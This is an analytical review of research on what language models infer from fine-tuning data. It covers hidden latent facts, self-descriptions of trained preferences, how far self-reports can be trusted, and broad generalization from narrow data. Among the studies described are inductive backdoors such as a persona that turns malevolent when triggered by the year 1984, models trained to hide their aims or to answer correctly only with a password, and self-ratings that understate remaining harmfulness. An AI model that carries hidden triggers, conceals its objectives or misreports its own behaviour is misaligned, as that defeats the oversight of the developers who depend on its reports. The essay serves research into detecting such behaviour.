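In Parity Learning, the training data show only whether sums of hidden variables are odd or even, and the test questions are about individual variables. GPT-3.5 models gave the correct value 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, whether the question was in Python or in English. They could also use the values in other ways, such as saying which of two words a program would print depending on whether a variable equalled 1, or whether two variables were equal. Llama 3 models also beat the baseline.

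The task may have been easier than it looks, because in about 6% of the sums repeats cancel to leave a single variable. That comes to roughly 1,900 of the 32,000 training examples, or 240 for each variable. A model could learn every value directly from these examples, without solving simultaneous equations. The study doesn't test whether the models did this. A version of the task without repeats would show whether they can infer values that no single example reveals.

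Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering other kinds of questions. After thousands of examples in which the answer was 0 or 1, they often gave a number where the question called for "True" or "False". On some questions this pushed their scores below 50%, even though they had learned something about the variables. For several tests, the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the right format. These examples used other variables, with values stated in the prompt, so they gave no information about the hidden ones.

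### When the latent has no name

All of these tasks give the model a label, such as "City 50337", which also shows that there is something to learn. Most realistic cases would have no such label. Someone who censors dangerous facts from a training set, for example, doesn't replace each one with a consistent code name.

The researchers designed Mixture of Functions to remove the label. They picked two functions from a list of five: x + 5, 3x, x/2 rounded down, the remainder after division by 2, and x − 1. Each document gave three input-output pairs from one of the two, with no hint that there was a second function. In half the documents, the researchers also left out the "x =" and "y =" before the numbers, in case the models used those symbols in place of a name.

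The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. To do this, they had to give about equal probability to two answers for the first pair in a document, then work out from that pair which function was in use. The researchers then asked the models which of the five functions could have produced the data. An answer counted only if it listed exactly the two right functions, and guessing two at random would succeed one time in ten. The models beat the baseline, but their scores were low and varied a lot between prompts and between fine-tuned models. They also beat the baseline at saying how many functions there were and at giving the largest or smallest possible output for an input.

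This shows that a name isn't strictly necessary, but it is weak support for anything more, because the models still had a cue. Before most of the questions, the researchers showed a prompt in the training format with the outputs blanked out, which they found helped. What the models had learned may therefore have been tied to the format, much as the other facts were tied to their labels. It is also striking that the models usually failed to pick the two functions from a list of five, since they had nearly mastered the prediction task, which required knowing both in some sense.

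### Learning from the prompt instead

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, by putting 10, 100 or 200 training examples in its prompt and asking the same questions. Averaged over the questions in each task, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five. It did essentially no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. It did learn something in the two function tasks, and it was better than the fine-tuned models at composing functions.

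Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. For most of the tasks, 200 examples are far more than an ideal reasoner would need, so the model had enough evidence but could not use it.

The researchers conclude that the model probably inferred the city during fine-tuning, rather than recalling memorised training examples when asked about City 50337 and working out the answer then. GPT-3.5 could not work out the answer even with the examples in its prompt, so it is unlikely to have done so from memory. This argument is persuasive for cities, coins and parity, but weaker for functions, which GPT-3.5 could partly infer from its prompt.

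The experiment's design favored fine-tuning, which limits its value as a general comparison of the two ways of learning. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples and the prompts at most 200, because GPT-3.5 could not take in much more text. The researchers had picked tasks on which they expected fine-tuning to succeed, and made no special effort to improve the prompts. They also didn't let the model write out its reasoning. A current model allowed to reason step by step would very probably be able to triangulate a city from its distances to other cities. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a stronger model, on some of the questions about cities. It did better than GPT-3.5 from the prompt but not as well as fine-tuned models.

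Lampinen and colleagues reached the opposite result a year later, with a fairer comparison. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole training set in its prompt, or an eighth of it for the largest sets, and compared this with fine-tuning on the same data. Besides the invented celebrities, they tested syllogisms with nonsense words. For example, the model should conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. They also built a network of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. Learning from the prompt beat fine-tuning on both tests, but it was hardly any better than fine-tuning when the training data gave only one fact about a category and the questions asked what followed from it.

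The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the experiments with Gemini, the training set explicitly includes the relevant facts, and the model has to find one or two sentences and draw a conclusion from them. In the coins task, each sentence is of little use alone, so the model must in effect average over hundreds. Fine-tuning does this kind of averaging because every example slightly adjusts the same weights. A model reading its prompt can more easily pick out two sentences and combine them.

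Learning from the prompt can also improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training set and write down what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than learning from the prompt. A developer who uses a model to expand or rewrite training text, as is now common, could therefore inadvertently add a censored fact that the original documents only implied.

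### Later experiments

Few researchers have repeated the five tasks. The reading list for Evans's 2026 primer includes four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning, and only one re-runs any of the original tasks on another model. In that paper, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's success on the city and function tasks depended heavily on which layers they fine-tuned.

*VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) extends the idea to images. In its experiments, models that process both images and text trained on pictures cut into patches, with the patches spread over separate examples. Afterwards, most of the models could identify the whole picture if the patches were not too small. They were less reliable when the question referred to a picture without showing it.

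Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a controlled world that resembles the locations task. He trained small models from scratch on the geometry of 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as ID numbers in seven types of problem, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models never saw coordinates, but they developed an internal map from which Park could read off the cities' positions. He then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model on one type of problem involving them. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other types of problem, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Adding distance problems to training on another type often made the results worse.

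This need not conflict with the locations task, where GPT-3.5 learned mainly from distances and could then talk about food. The hidden city in that task was Paris, and GPT-3.5 already had a great deal of information about it. Park's model had no prior information about the invented cities and had to place them on its map from scratch. His result therefore fits the view that fine-tuning on distances can link a new label to a familiar place but is poor at teaching a model about a place absent from its earlier training. The result is only suggestive, since his models were tiny compared with GPT-3.5 and had learned only geometry.

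Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used almost the same world to test how much generalization after fine-tuning depends on luck. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new type of angle problem, with cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on problems that mixed the two groups. The models had done about equally well in pretraining, yet their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. The typical model got 89% of the unmixed problems right, and models that failed on mixed problems did as well on unmixed ones as models that succeeded.

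The same thing may explain the weak correlation between computing a function and defining it, since success at the trained task also only weakly predicted what else a model could do there. It also suggests a limit to what the GPT-3.5 experiments can establish. Treutlein and colleagues repeated each one at least ten times with new data, which guards against a lucky choice of labels or examples. But every run started from some version of GPT-3.5, so repetition could not reveal how much the results depended on accidents of its pretraining. The different results for x − 1 and x + 5 might be due to one such accident, and another equally capable model might define x + 5 but fail on x − 1.

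## Can a model recover an objective that its training choices only imply?

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to always choose the riskier of two options. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in the training data labelled the risky option or described the model. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models and tested preferences that are much harder to spot.

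### Risky choices and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to take the gamble every time, then asked it several kinds of question. In one, they asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and told it to answer in a single word. In another, they told it that they had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked which way. In a third, they asked it to give its attitude to risk as a number from 0 to 100. They classed all of its answers as self-aware, meaning that the answers matched the trained behaviour.

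The model's self-description reflected more than its original tendencies, because Gemma 2 9B was the third most risk-averse of the twelve models whose attitudes to risk Buchanan and Foster measured. Wang and colleagues also trained one version of Gemma 3 12B to always choose the risky option and another to always choose the safe one, and found that each could identify its own inclination. The self-descriptions therefore depended on which choices the models were trained to make, not just on being trained on gambles.

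Still, a perfect score is weaker evidence of self-description than it seems, because "Risk or safety?" is itself a choice between a risky option and a safe one. A model in the habit of picking the risky option could answer "risk" without describing itself. The question about fine-tuning is harder to answer out of habit because it is about what somebody did to the model. A model can also learn a behavior and fail to report it, as happened with Wang and colleagues' model that gambled only after a trigger.

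Bozoukov and colleagues used the same approach on two other tasks from the original study, with these results:

| What the training rewarded | Model | Example of what the researchers asked | Answers classed as self-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the gamble | Gemma 2 9B | Whether it prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | How secure its code is, from 0 to 100 | 82% |
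| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of ten words it wants the user to say | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | A film title containing the word it wants to hear | 68% |

The word game, Make Me Say, comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. The model has to get the user to say a target word while hiding its aim, and it loses if the user can guess that aim afterwards. A good move might be a question about weddings, which makes sense only as a step towards something later in the conversation. The researchers asked the trained model to define the word it wanted to hear, to describe a situation where the word would come up naturally, and to pick the word from a list of ten: pipe, jungle, library, balloon, ring, water, frame, wheel, park and jar. Random guessing would pick the right word one time in ten.

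A score of about 70% is far better than guessing, and the model can't have been repeating its own lines, since the rules forbid it to say the word. But it may not have learned a goal. After many conversations that end in "ring", a model may simply associate its situation with rings, and it would then pick that word from almost any list. Asking which word it is trying to keep the user from saying would help to separate the two explanations. If the answer is still "ring", the model has learned only the association.

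### Learning a character's tastes

Plunkett and colleagues set a harder problem, in which no single choice reveals the objective. They invented 100 characters, including Macbeth, each with five random weights and each shopping for something different (Thor, for example, chooses between refrigerators). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all, with three passes through the data.

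They first checked whether the models had learned to choose as the characters would, by estimating the weights behind 50 new choices for each character. These weights correlated with the characters' true weights at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Next the researchers again showed the models two products, but asked them to report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating their decision. They averaged ten reports for each character. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

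Common sense explains very little of these figures. A model that had only half learned Macbeth's tastes might still lean towards large, quiet flats, and could then describe its weights fairly well by reporting common preferences. To check for this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, whose reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01.

This is the best evidence that a model can combine many uninformative choices into a preference and then put it into words. But the reports are rough, since a correlation of .54 means they account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. As with the coins and functions, the models were much better at using what they had learned than at stating it.

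Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that longer training can close most of this gap. They repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, again with 100 characters. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, chose well, and its learned weights matched the true ones at .82. But its reports matched the learned weights at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the two figures were .92 and .83, although no training example involved a report. At 32 choices per step, the model had by then seen about 96,000 choices, far more than GPT-4o had. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model could follow a preference but not describe it.

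This delay does not always occur. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 4 models under 15 settings, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. Some runs of the 31-billion-weight version scored at least .9 on choices and .8 on reports. All the other runs with strong choices scored .3 or lower on reports. Two models can therefore make nearly the same choices but differ greatly in how well they describe those choices.

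Reasoning also seems to help. Atkinson and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 model at various stages of training with written reasoning switched on, and its reports were fairly accurate throughout, with no early slump. This was a single run, and they don't explain the result. The model may have made imaginary choices in its reasoning and worked out the weights from those. If so, it was observing its own behaviour, which the experimenters had tried to prevent by keeping choices and reports in separate conversations.

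### Training models to report better

Plunkett and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models a second time, to answer the reporting question with the true weights of 50 characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found for people describing their own choices is about .80.

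The second round of training contained no information about the characters in the test, so the models must already have learned more about Macbeth's tastes than they had reported. Similarly, the GPT-3.5 models' preferences between answers revealed a coin's bias even though their answers did not.

The gain also carried over to preferences the researchers had not trained. They kept 100 more characters out of the choice data, so a model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer had to rely on what it already associated with him. Training on reports raised the correlation for these characters from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini.

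Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the training improves self-description in general. This result is weaker evidence than the Macbeth results because the weights are no longer random. A model presumably chooses Valjean's cereal based on what people tend to like, and it can use the same information to report the weights. The training may have taught it little more than how to express such guesses on a scale from −100 to 100. To rule this out, one could check whether a model's reports match its own weights better than they match another model's.

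Other researchers have tried to train models to disclose a wider range of things. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers start with many copies of a model, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then train one LoRA adapter to make the copies describe their behaviours, and test it on copies left out of the adapter's training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports on training models to confess to hidden objectives, but those objectives came from instructions in the prompt. The paper warns that the results may not hold for objectives a model learned from training examples.

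### Whose preference is it?

A model can report Macbeth's tastes correctly without sharing them. Plunkett and colleagues told the models to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of other people, and then to imagine being Macbeth. The models may have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings as a fact about Macbeth, just as GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 is Paris. Although the researchers asked how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, a model could answer by recalling what it knows about the character. Asking the models which flat they would recommend to a user would have been a simple way to find out whether Macbeth's tastes had affected their own advice, but the researchers did not do this.

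The experiments with risky choices avoid this problem but hardly test inference. The natural next step would be to combine the two designs by training a model on choices that are presented as its own and follow finely graded hidden weights, then asking it what it values.

Buchanan and Foster (July 2026) come part of the way. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to have a precise attitude to risk when asked which of two investment portfolios it prefers. In their formula, the value of a portfolio is

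V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of μ, and β measures aversion to risk. They estimated β at about 0.009 for the original model, then trained one copy towards 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another towards 0.0045. On pairs of portfolios that were not in the training data, the estimates came out at 0.000087 and 0.004560.

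Their estimates imply large differences in behaviour. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, and a less volatile one 8% and 20%. The copy that is nearly indifferent to risk would choose the riskier portfolio about 98% of the time, the more cautious copy about 21%, and the original model about 43%. The original model is the most risk-averse of the three by β, but its choices are also much less consistent.

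The estimates are close to the targets, and the differences are too small to matter in practice. However, they miss by about 4.3 and 3.5 of the reported standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that both lie within them. A more serious limitation is that the more cautious copy's preferences were less stable in one respect than the original model's. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the other two shifted the odds between those two more than it had before the training.

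The study shows that developers can give a model a chosen preference with great precision. It doesn't show that a model can infer one from choices, because the training data contained much more than choices. For each pair of portfolios, the researchers calculated the exact log-odds that the target preference implies, and trained the model to reproduce that number:

log-odds of choosing A over B = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

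Here Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the portfolios, and κ sets how consistently the model picks the better one. With exact log-odds, two suitable pairs are enough to solve for κ and β. Choices alone would give far less information. Buchanan and Foster didn't ask the models to describe their new attitude, so the study tests prediction and not verbalisation.

### When words and choices come apart

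If one disposition controlled both a model's self-reports about risk and its behavior, changing that disposition would change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added steering vectors to the activations rather than fine-tuning the models, and measured the effect on two personality questionnaires and two gambling games. In one game, the player pumps up a balloon for growing rewards but loses them if it bursts.

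The results depended on how the researchers made the vector. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-loving or outgoing people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the play in none of 40. A change counted only if it clearly exceeded the effect of random vectors. Vectors derived from the model's own bolder and more timid moves changed the play in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. By combining two vectors, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while playing boldly, or the reverse.

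This seems to conflict with the risky-choice experiments, in which training on choices alone changed the self-description. The results may differ because one learned change was more general than the other. On average, a vector that Kocielnik and colleagues made from the model's own moves in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. There is no reason to expect a vector that means something like "turn over more cards" to affect answers to a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues trained their models on a variety of scenarios, in which "take risks" was the simplest thing the right answers had in common. If this explanation is correct, training on varied choices should give better self-descriptions than training on many choices of the same kind. None of these studies tested that directly.

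Kocielnik and colleagues' results also mean that a correct self-report is poor evidence that a model has taken on a goal, because something that makes a model call itself a risk-taker may not change its choices at all.

### Is an accurate report introspection?

Researchers disagree about what a model does when it correctly calls itself risk-seeking. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the model must be using privileged access to its own internals, because the training data never described it. He also cites Wang and colleagues' finding that a model describes itself correctly even when it has learned only a steering vector.

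But that finding fits a simpler explanation just as well, which is that training changes both what a model says and what it chooses, with neither depending on the other. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that this may also explain their own results.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input doesn't reveal and the model forms a representation about those states. Using an internal state isn't enough, since a model does that even when it classifies a film review as positive, which nobody would call introspection. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with good controls against guessing from the input, but point out that the models may be retrieving stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as they make it.

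This dispute matters less for whether a model can recover a hidden objective than for whether its reports can be trusted. A model that has stored Macbeth's weights as facts has still inferred them from choices that never state them. But if a model's report and its behaviour only share a common cause, the report may become inaccurate as soon as something else affects either one.

### How far to trust self-reports

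Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that what models say about themselves is mostly generic. They tested models from six companies on nine kinds of behaviour. For instance, they measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer in each subject when the user objects. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and checked whether it could identify the situations where the behaviour was more common.

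When the models saw only a description of the situations, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (r = .04). Showing them the exact test questions raised this to .24. Asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of .28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly still (.35). The models seemed able to predict something about how AI systems behave, but very little about how they differed from other systems. Asking about "you" reliably made the answers more flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

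Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both known to make models harmful in general. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. In one version of the self-rating, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

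Across 15 models, the self-ratings rose and fell with the measured harmfulness (rank correlation .79). Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about itself can serve as a useful warning sign, alongside tests of its behaviour.

The trivia models are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They had learned to give wrong answers, and if a model started out well behaved, "evil" is the wrong answer when it is asked whether it is good or evil. Such a model could call itself evil without any self-knowledge, and training on correct answers would reverse the effect. Consistent with this explanation, the trivia models rated themselves as most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they had to give a number. The models trained on insecure code are less open to this objection, but their self-ratings changed much less, averaging .36 on a scale from 0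 to 1 after the harmful training and .23 after the repair.

The two studies also tested different abilities. Vaugrante and colleagues' models had to notice a large change in a single broad trait with a common name, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to know how a tendency that nobody had deliberately trained varied from one situation to another. A model could easily do the first and fail at the second. The risky-choice experiments resemble Vaugrante and colleagues' study in this respect, so their high scores are weak evidence that a model could describe subtler goals.

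Blandfort and Pawar's objection doesn't apply to Macbeth's weights, which are subtle. The weights are random numbers, so a model can't guess them from general knowledge of AI systems or flat-hunters, and the near-zero scores of the original models confirm this. A model can therefore describe some fine-grained preferences specific to its own training, at least when the training repeated them many times and attached them to a name. Developers would most want to hear about preferences that a model acquires without a label or by accident, but nobody has shown that models can describe those.

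Even in Vaugrante and colleagues' study, the self-ratings could mislead a developer into thinking that a repaired model was nearly back to normal. The second round of training cut the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness from .62 to .14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43, compared with .07 before any fine-tuning. The gap came mainly from the two smaller sizes of GPT-4.1, and the smallest model trained on insecure code was slightly more harmful after the repair than before it.

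## When does a model act on what it has inferred?

A model can infer a hidden fact, or a character's tastes, without changing its behavior. When the training examples are its own replies, with no label to attach the knowledge to, training can affect its behavior much more broadly.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a separate study from the one on risky choices, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) looked at how far this can go. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small, narrow sets of answers and then asked it about other topics. They repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the results are not specific to GPT-4.1.

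### From bird names to the 19th century

The simplest dataset had 208 examples. In each one, a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name that people used in the 19th century but don't use today. After three passes through the data, the model acted in many other contexts as though it were still the 19th century. When the researchers asked how many states the US has, it said 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

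Two similar datasets had similar effects. Training on the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes made it give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Habit alone can't explain these results, because a habit of giving old names for birds might extend to fish but not to the number of American states. The bird names share a historical period, and the model carried that period over to other subjects. It may have picked up a loose set of behaviours that share only the assumption that it is the 19th century. The researchers don't claim that it settled on one coherent Victorian character.

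### Answers that add up to a person

Every archaic bird name points to the same period, so the model hardly had to combine evidence. It had to combine more in a second experiment, for which the researchers wrote 90 answers to personal questions that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite music. Each answer is harmless and does not identify him by itself. After training on these answers, the model adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

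This comes closer than the risky choices to testing whether a model can assemble an identity from weak clues and then act on it. But it has the same limitation as the hidden cities. Hitler is one of the most written-about people in history, so the model only had to identify someone already described in its training data.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained the model only on the benevolent goals of the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the sequels to *The Terminator*. In the first film, which is set in 1984, he plays a killer robot. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer robot's malevolent goals, although no training example mentioned that year or contained such a goal.

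The reversal is hard to explain unless the model had connected the goals with the character, because a model that had only learned to be benevolent would have stayed benevolent in 1984. A developer could badly misjudge an implicit objective like this one, because "protect people" explains every training example, and any test that left out the year would have suggested that the model had learned that objective.

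In the last experiment, each training prompt contained a code with a number in it, and the model learned to act as the American president with that number, so that 16 meant Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could play them when it saw their numbers. Some runs succeeded and others failed, though they differed only in their random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, while the training loss fell smoothly.

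A model can do well on the training examples by memorising which code goes with which president, so discovering the rule barely improves the loss. That would explain why the loss shows no sign of the jump. Betley and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise after it has fitted its training data. A developer can therefore tell little from a smooth loss curve about whether the model has begun to act on something the data only imply.

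### From economics to politics

No company would train a customer-service model on data as peculiar as archaic bird names. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that a company might plausibly choose. They wrote 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the optimal tax base, and had Anthropic's Claude answer each one from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced points of view. The answers are dry and factually defensible, and they mention no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

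They then asked the models about ten other topics, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. The original GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). Before fine-tuning, the average score was about .58. The table shows how far fine-tuning moved the average, with negative numbers for shifts to the right. The last column is for Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B.

| Training data | Examples | Shift in GPT-4.1 | Shift in Gemma 3 |
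|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −.20 | −.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +.20 | +.09 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −.05 | −.06 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −.13 | not reported |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +.15 | not reported |
| Balanced business advice | 62 | −.01 | not reported |
| Workplace advice stressing diversity | 50 | +.15 | +.05 |

In GPT-4.1, both economics sets shifted the answers on all ten topics, while answers about things like jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Judges from three other model families largely agreed on the direction of the shifts but agreed less on their size. The business advice is the most worrying case. It covers questions such as whether a firm should issue bonds or borrow from a bank, yet its effect was about two thirds to three quarters as large as that of the academic answers.

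The balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. On a separate test with two answers to choose from, the original model picked the left-wing one 70% of the time, the balanced version 59% and the right-leaning version 42%. So something other than a right-leaning stance may account for about two fifths of the right-leaning version's shift on that test. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing connotations compared with GPT-4.1's usual views.

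On this test, the balanced set moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning set did. The researchers describe the replication as directionally consistent, but the test provides no evidence that Gemma picked up the slant of the right-leaning economics answers. The two-answer test provides some evidence that it did, since Gemma chose the left-wing answer 39% of the time before fine-tuning, 32% after the balanced set and 21% after the right-leaning one. The effect of the left-leaning set is clear on both tests.

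Musical taste had an even stronger effect than economics on some measures. One training set consists of 100 short answers that express a preference for country music over hip-hop and contain no politics. The researchers gave the resulting model the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties. The model's agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, was 89%, compared with 24% for the original GPT-4.1. The model trained on right-leaning economics still agreed most with the Greens. Perhaps a taste for country music is better evidence of who is speaking than an argument about tax, which many kinds of people can make.

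Another result fits less well with the idea that the models inferred an identity. Graham and colleagues asked the models questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road and whether to stir clockwise. The models trained on right-leaning economics chose options such as "right" and "starboard" about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for the models trained on left-leaning economics. Conservatives don't tend to stir in a particular direction, so this looks like an association between words. Some of the political shift could have the same cause.

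### Inference or amplification?

A model might need fine-tuning to infer the politics behind a set of economics answers, or it might infer them easily and need fine-tuning only to act on them. To find out which, Graham and colleagues prompted the original GPT-4.1 with five of the training examples, described them as its own earlier answers, and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples.

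On new economics questions, five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples shifted the model's answers by −.21, compared with −.26 after fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones by +.17, compared with +.24. On the other ten topics, the left-leaning examples shifted answers by about +.15, roughly three quarters of the fine-tuned shift. The right-leaning examples had almost no effect on average (−.01), and on criminal justice they shifted answers slightly to the left.

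The researchers conclude that prompting shows which way the model will shift and fine-tuning shifts it further. That describes the left-leaning set well, but not the right-leaning one. Even the leftward shift may not come entirely from the content of the examples. Putting five answers from a snobbish lover of classical music in the prompt also moved the model left, by about .11, whereas fine-tuning on such answers moved it very slightly right. Any prompt that invites GPT-4.1 to have opinions may bring out its own left-leaning ones.

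Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning prompts cancels out a general push of this kind. On the other topics, the prompted models were about .16 apart and the fine-tuned models about .40, so by this measure prompting reproduces around two fifths of the effect.

The right-leaning set had almost no effect when used as a prompt, so fine-tuning on it seems to have done more than amplify what prompting already does. But the prompted model may have inferred the politics without acting on them. GPT-4.1 has learned from its training text that people who want low taxes on capital often favour tougher sentencing too. Its earlier training as an assistant may stop it from answering that way itself, and fine-tuning may weaken that restraint. If so, the model makes the same inference under both methods, but acts on it only after fine-tuning. One could check this by asking the prompted model what the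 person who wrote the five answers probably thinks about crime.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support for this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained or prompted models to show one trait, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the effect on 23 others. The side effects of putting eight examples in the prompt predicted those of fine-tuning well in the version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B that had not yet been trained as an assistant (rank correlation .67), but poorly in the assistant version (.16). Training as an assistant seems to make a model less likely to adopt a different persona because of a few examples in its prompt.

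Graham and colleagues also tried their method on other researchers' data. With examples in which a model claims to be conscious, prompting produced 27% of the expected opinions on average, close to the 32% from fine-tuning. But the results for individual opinions could differ widely, with the prompted model wanting more power 87% of the time and the fine-tuned one 51%. With examples of insecure code, prompting did not reproduce the harmful behaviour at all. A developer who used a few examples in a prompt to preview a fine-tuning run could therefore miss the most serious effects.

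### Why the broad hypothesis wins

The bird names are equally consistent with a much narrower lesson, which is to be old-fashioned only when someone asks about birds. Betley and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why the model learned the broader one. A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic names, so the data soon rule out the hypothesis that nothing has changed. But every training prompt asks for a bird, and the broad and narrow hypotheses predict the same answers to those prompts, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

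Betley and colleagues argue that the prior should favour the broad hypothesis. GPT-4.1's pretraining text includes many 19th-century speakers but presumably none who are Victorian only when discussing birds, so the model should already have a representation of the first kind of speaker but not the second. Because the fine-tuning was brief and used LoRA, it probably had to rely on existing representations. They also cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues with harmful medical advice. For the same training performance, making a model harmful only about medicine required a larger change to the weights than making it harmful in general. Fine-tuning should therefore tend to produce the general behaviour if it favours small changes.

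In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalise this idea. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training mostly determines which of them the assistant is. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who uses archaic bird names is probably from the 19th century, and someone who slips security flaws into code is probably careless or malicious.

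If the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the code is no longer evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code with such requests added does not make the model harmful in general, as the account predicts. This technique, called inoculation prompting, provides some of the best support for the account because it changes what the replies imply without changing the replies themselves. Betley and colleagues expect it to work on their datasets too, but a developer has to know which unwanted lesson the model might learn before writing the request.

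The setting in which a model learns a behaviour also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). They then measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so under almost every prompt, while those trained under some more unusual prompts mostly did so only under the training prompt. Across the experiments, the less the model's internal state under a prompt resembled its default state, the more specific the behaviour was to that prompt, with an average correlation of .72 for one model and .59 for the other. This fits the idea that when a prompt describes an odd character,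 the model naturally infers that this character likes goblins. The questions about birds describe no character, so training on them is more likely to change the model's usual one.

Betley and colleagues also found that the model adopted the Hitler persona only in the presence of distinctive formatting if the biographical answers had that formatting and most of the other training examples were ordinary ones without it. The ordinary examples were evidence against the hypothesis that the persona always applied, and the formatting made it easy to infer that the persona applied only when the formatting was present.

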